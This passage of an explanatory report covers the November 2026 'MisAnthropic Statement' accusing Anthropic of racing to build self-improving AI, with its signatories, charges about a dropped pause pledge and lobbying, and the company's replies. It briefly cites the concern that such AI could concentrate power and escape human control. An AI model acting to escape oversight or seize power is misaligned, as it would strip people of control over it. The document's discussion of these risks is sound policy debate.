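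The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and calls it "not a safe AI company".

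The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers based their case on charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause alone, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

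The signatories did not agree on a better plan. Some want to stop the development of superintelligence, while another, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but weak evidence that its signatories want companies to slow down.

Some of Anthropic's former allies in AI safety have gone further. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson defended the race to the top in the same article, saying the company had tried to show that careful development could succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This general defence did not address the charges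 about the pause or the lobbying.

Amodei gave a fuller defence two days later, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. He wrote that the company had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still thought it possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic's case for staying ahead is weaker against OpenAI than against a reckless company. If the chance of disaster were 20% with Anthropic in front and 25% with a similarly careful competitor in front, raising Anthropic's chance of winning by 25 points would justify only 1.25 points of extra risk. Anthropic could make a stronger case by showing that its competitors are much less careful, or that it would use a lead to slow down long enough to matter.
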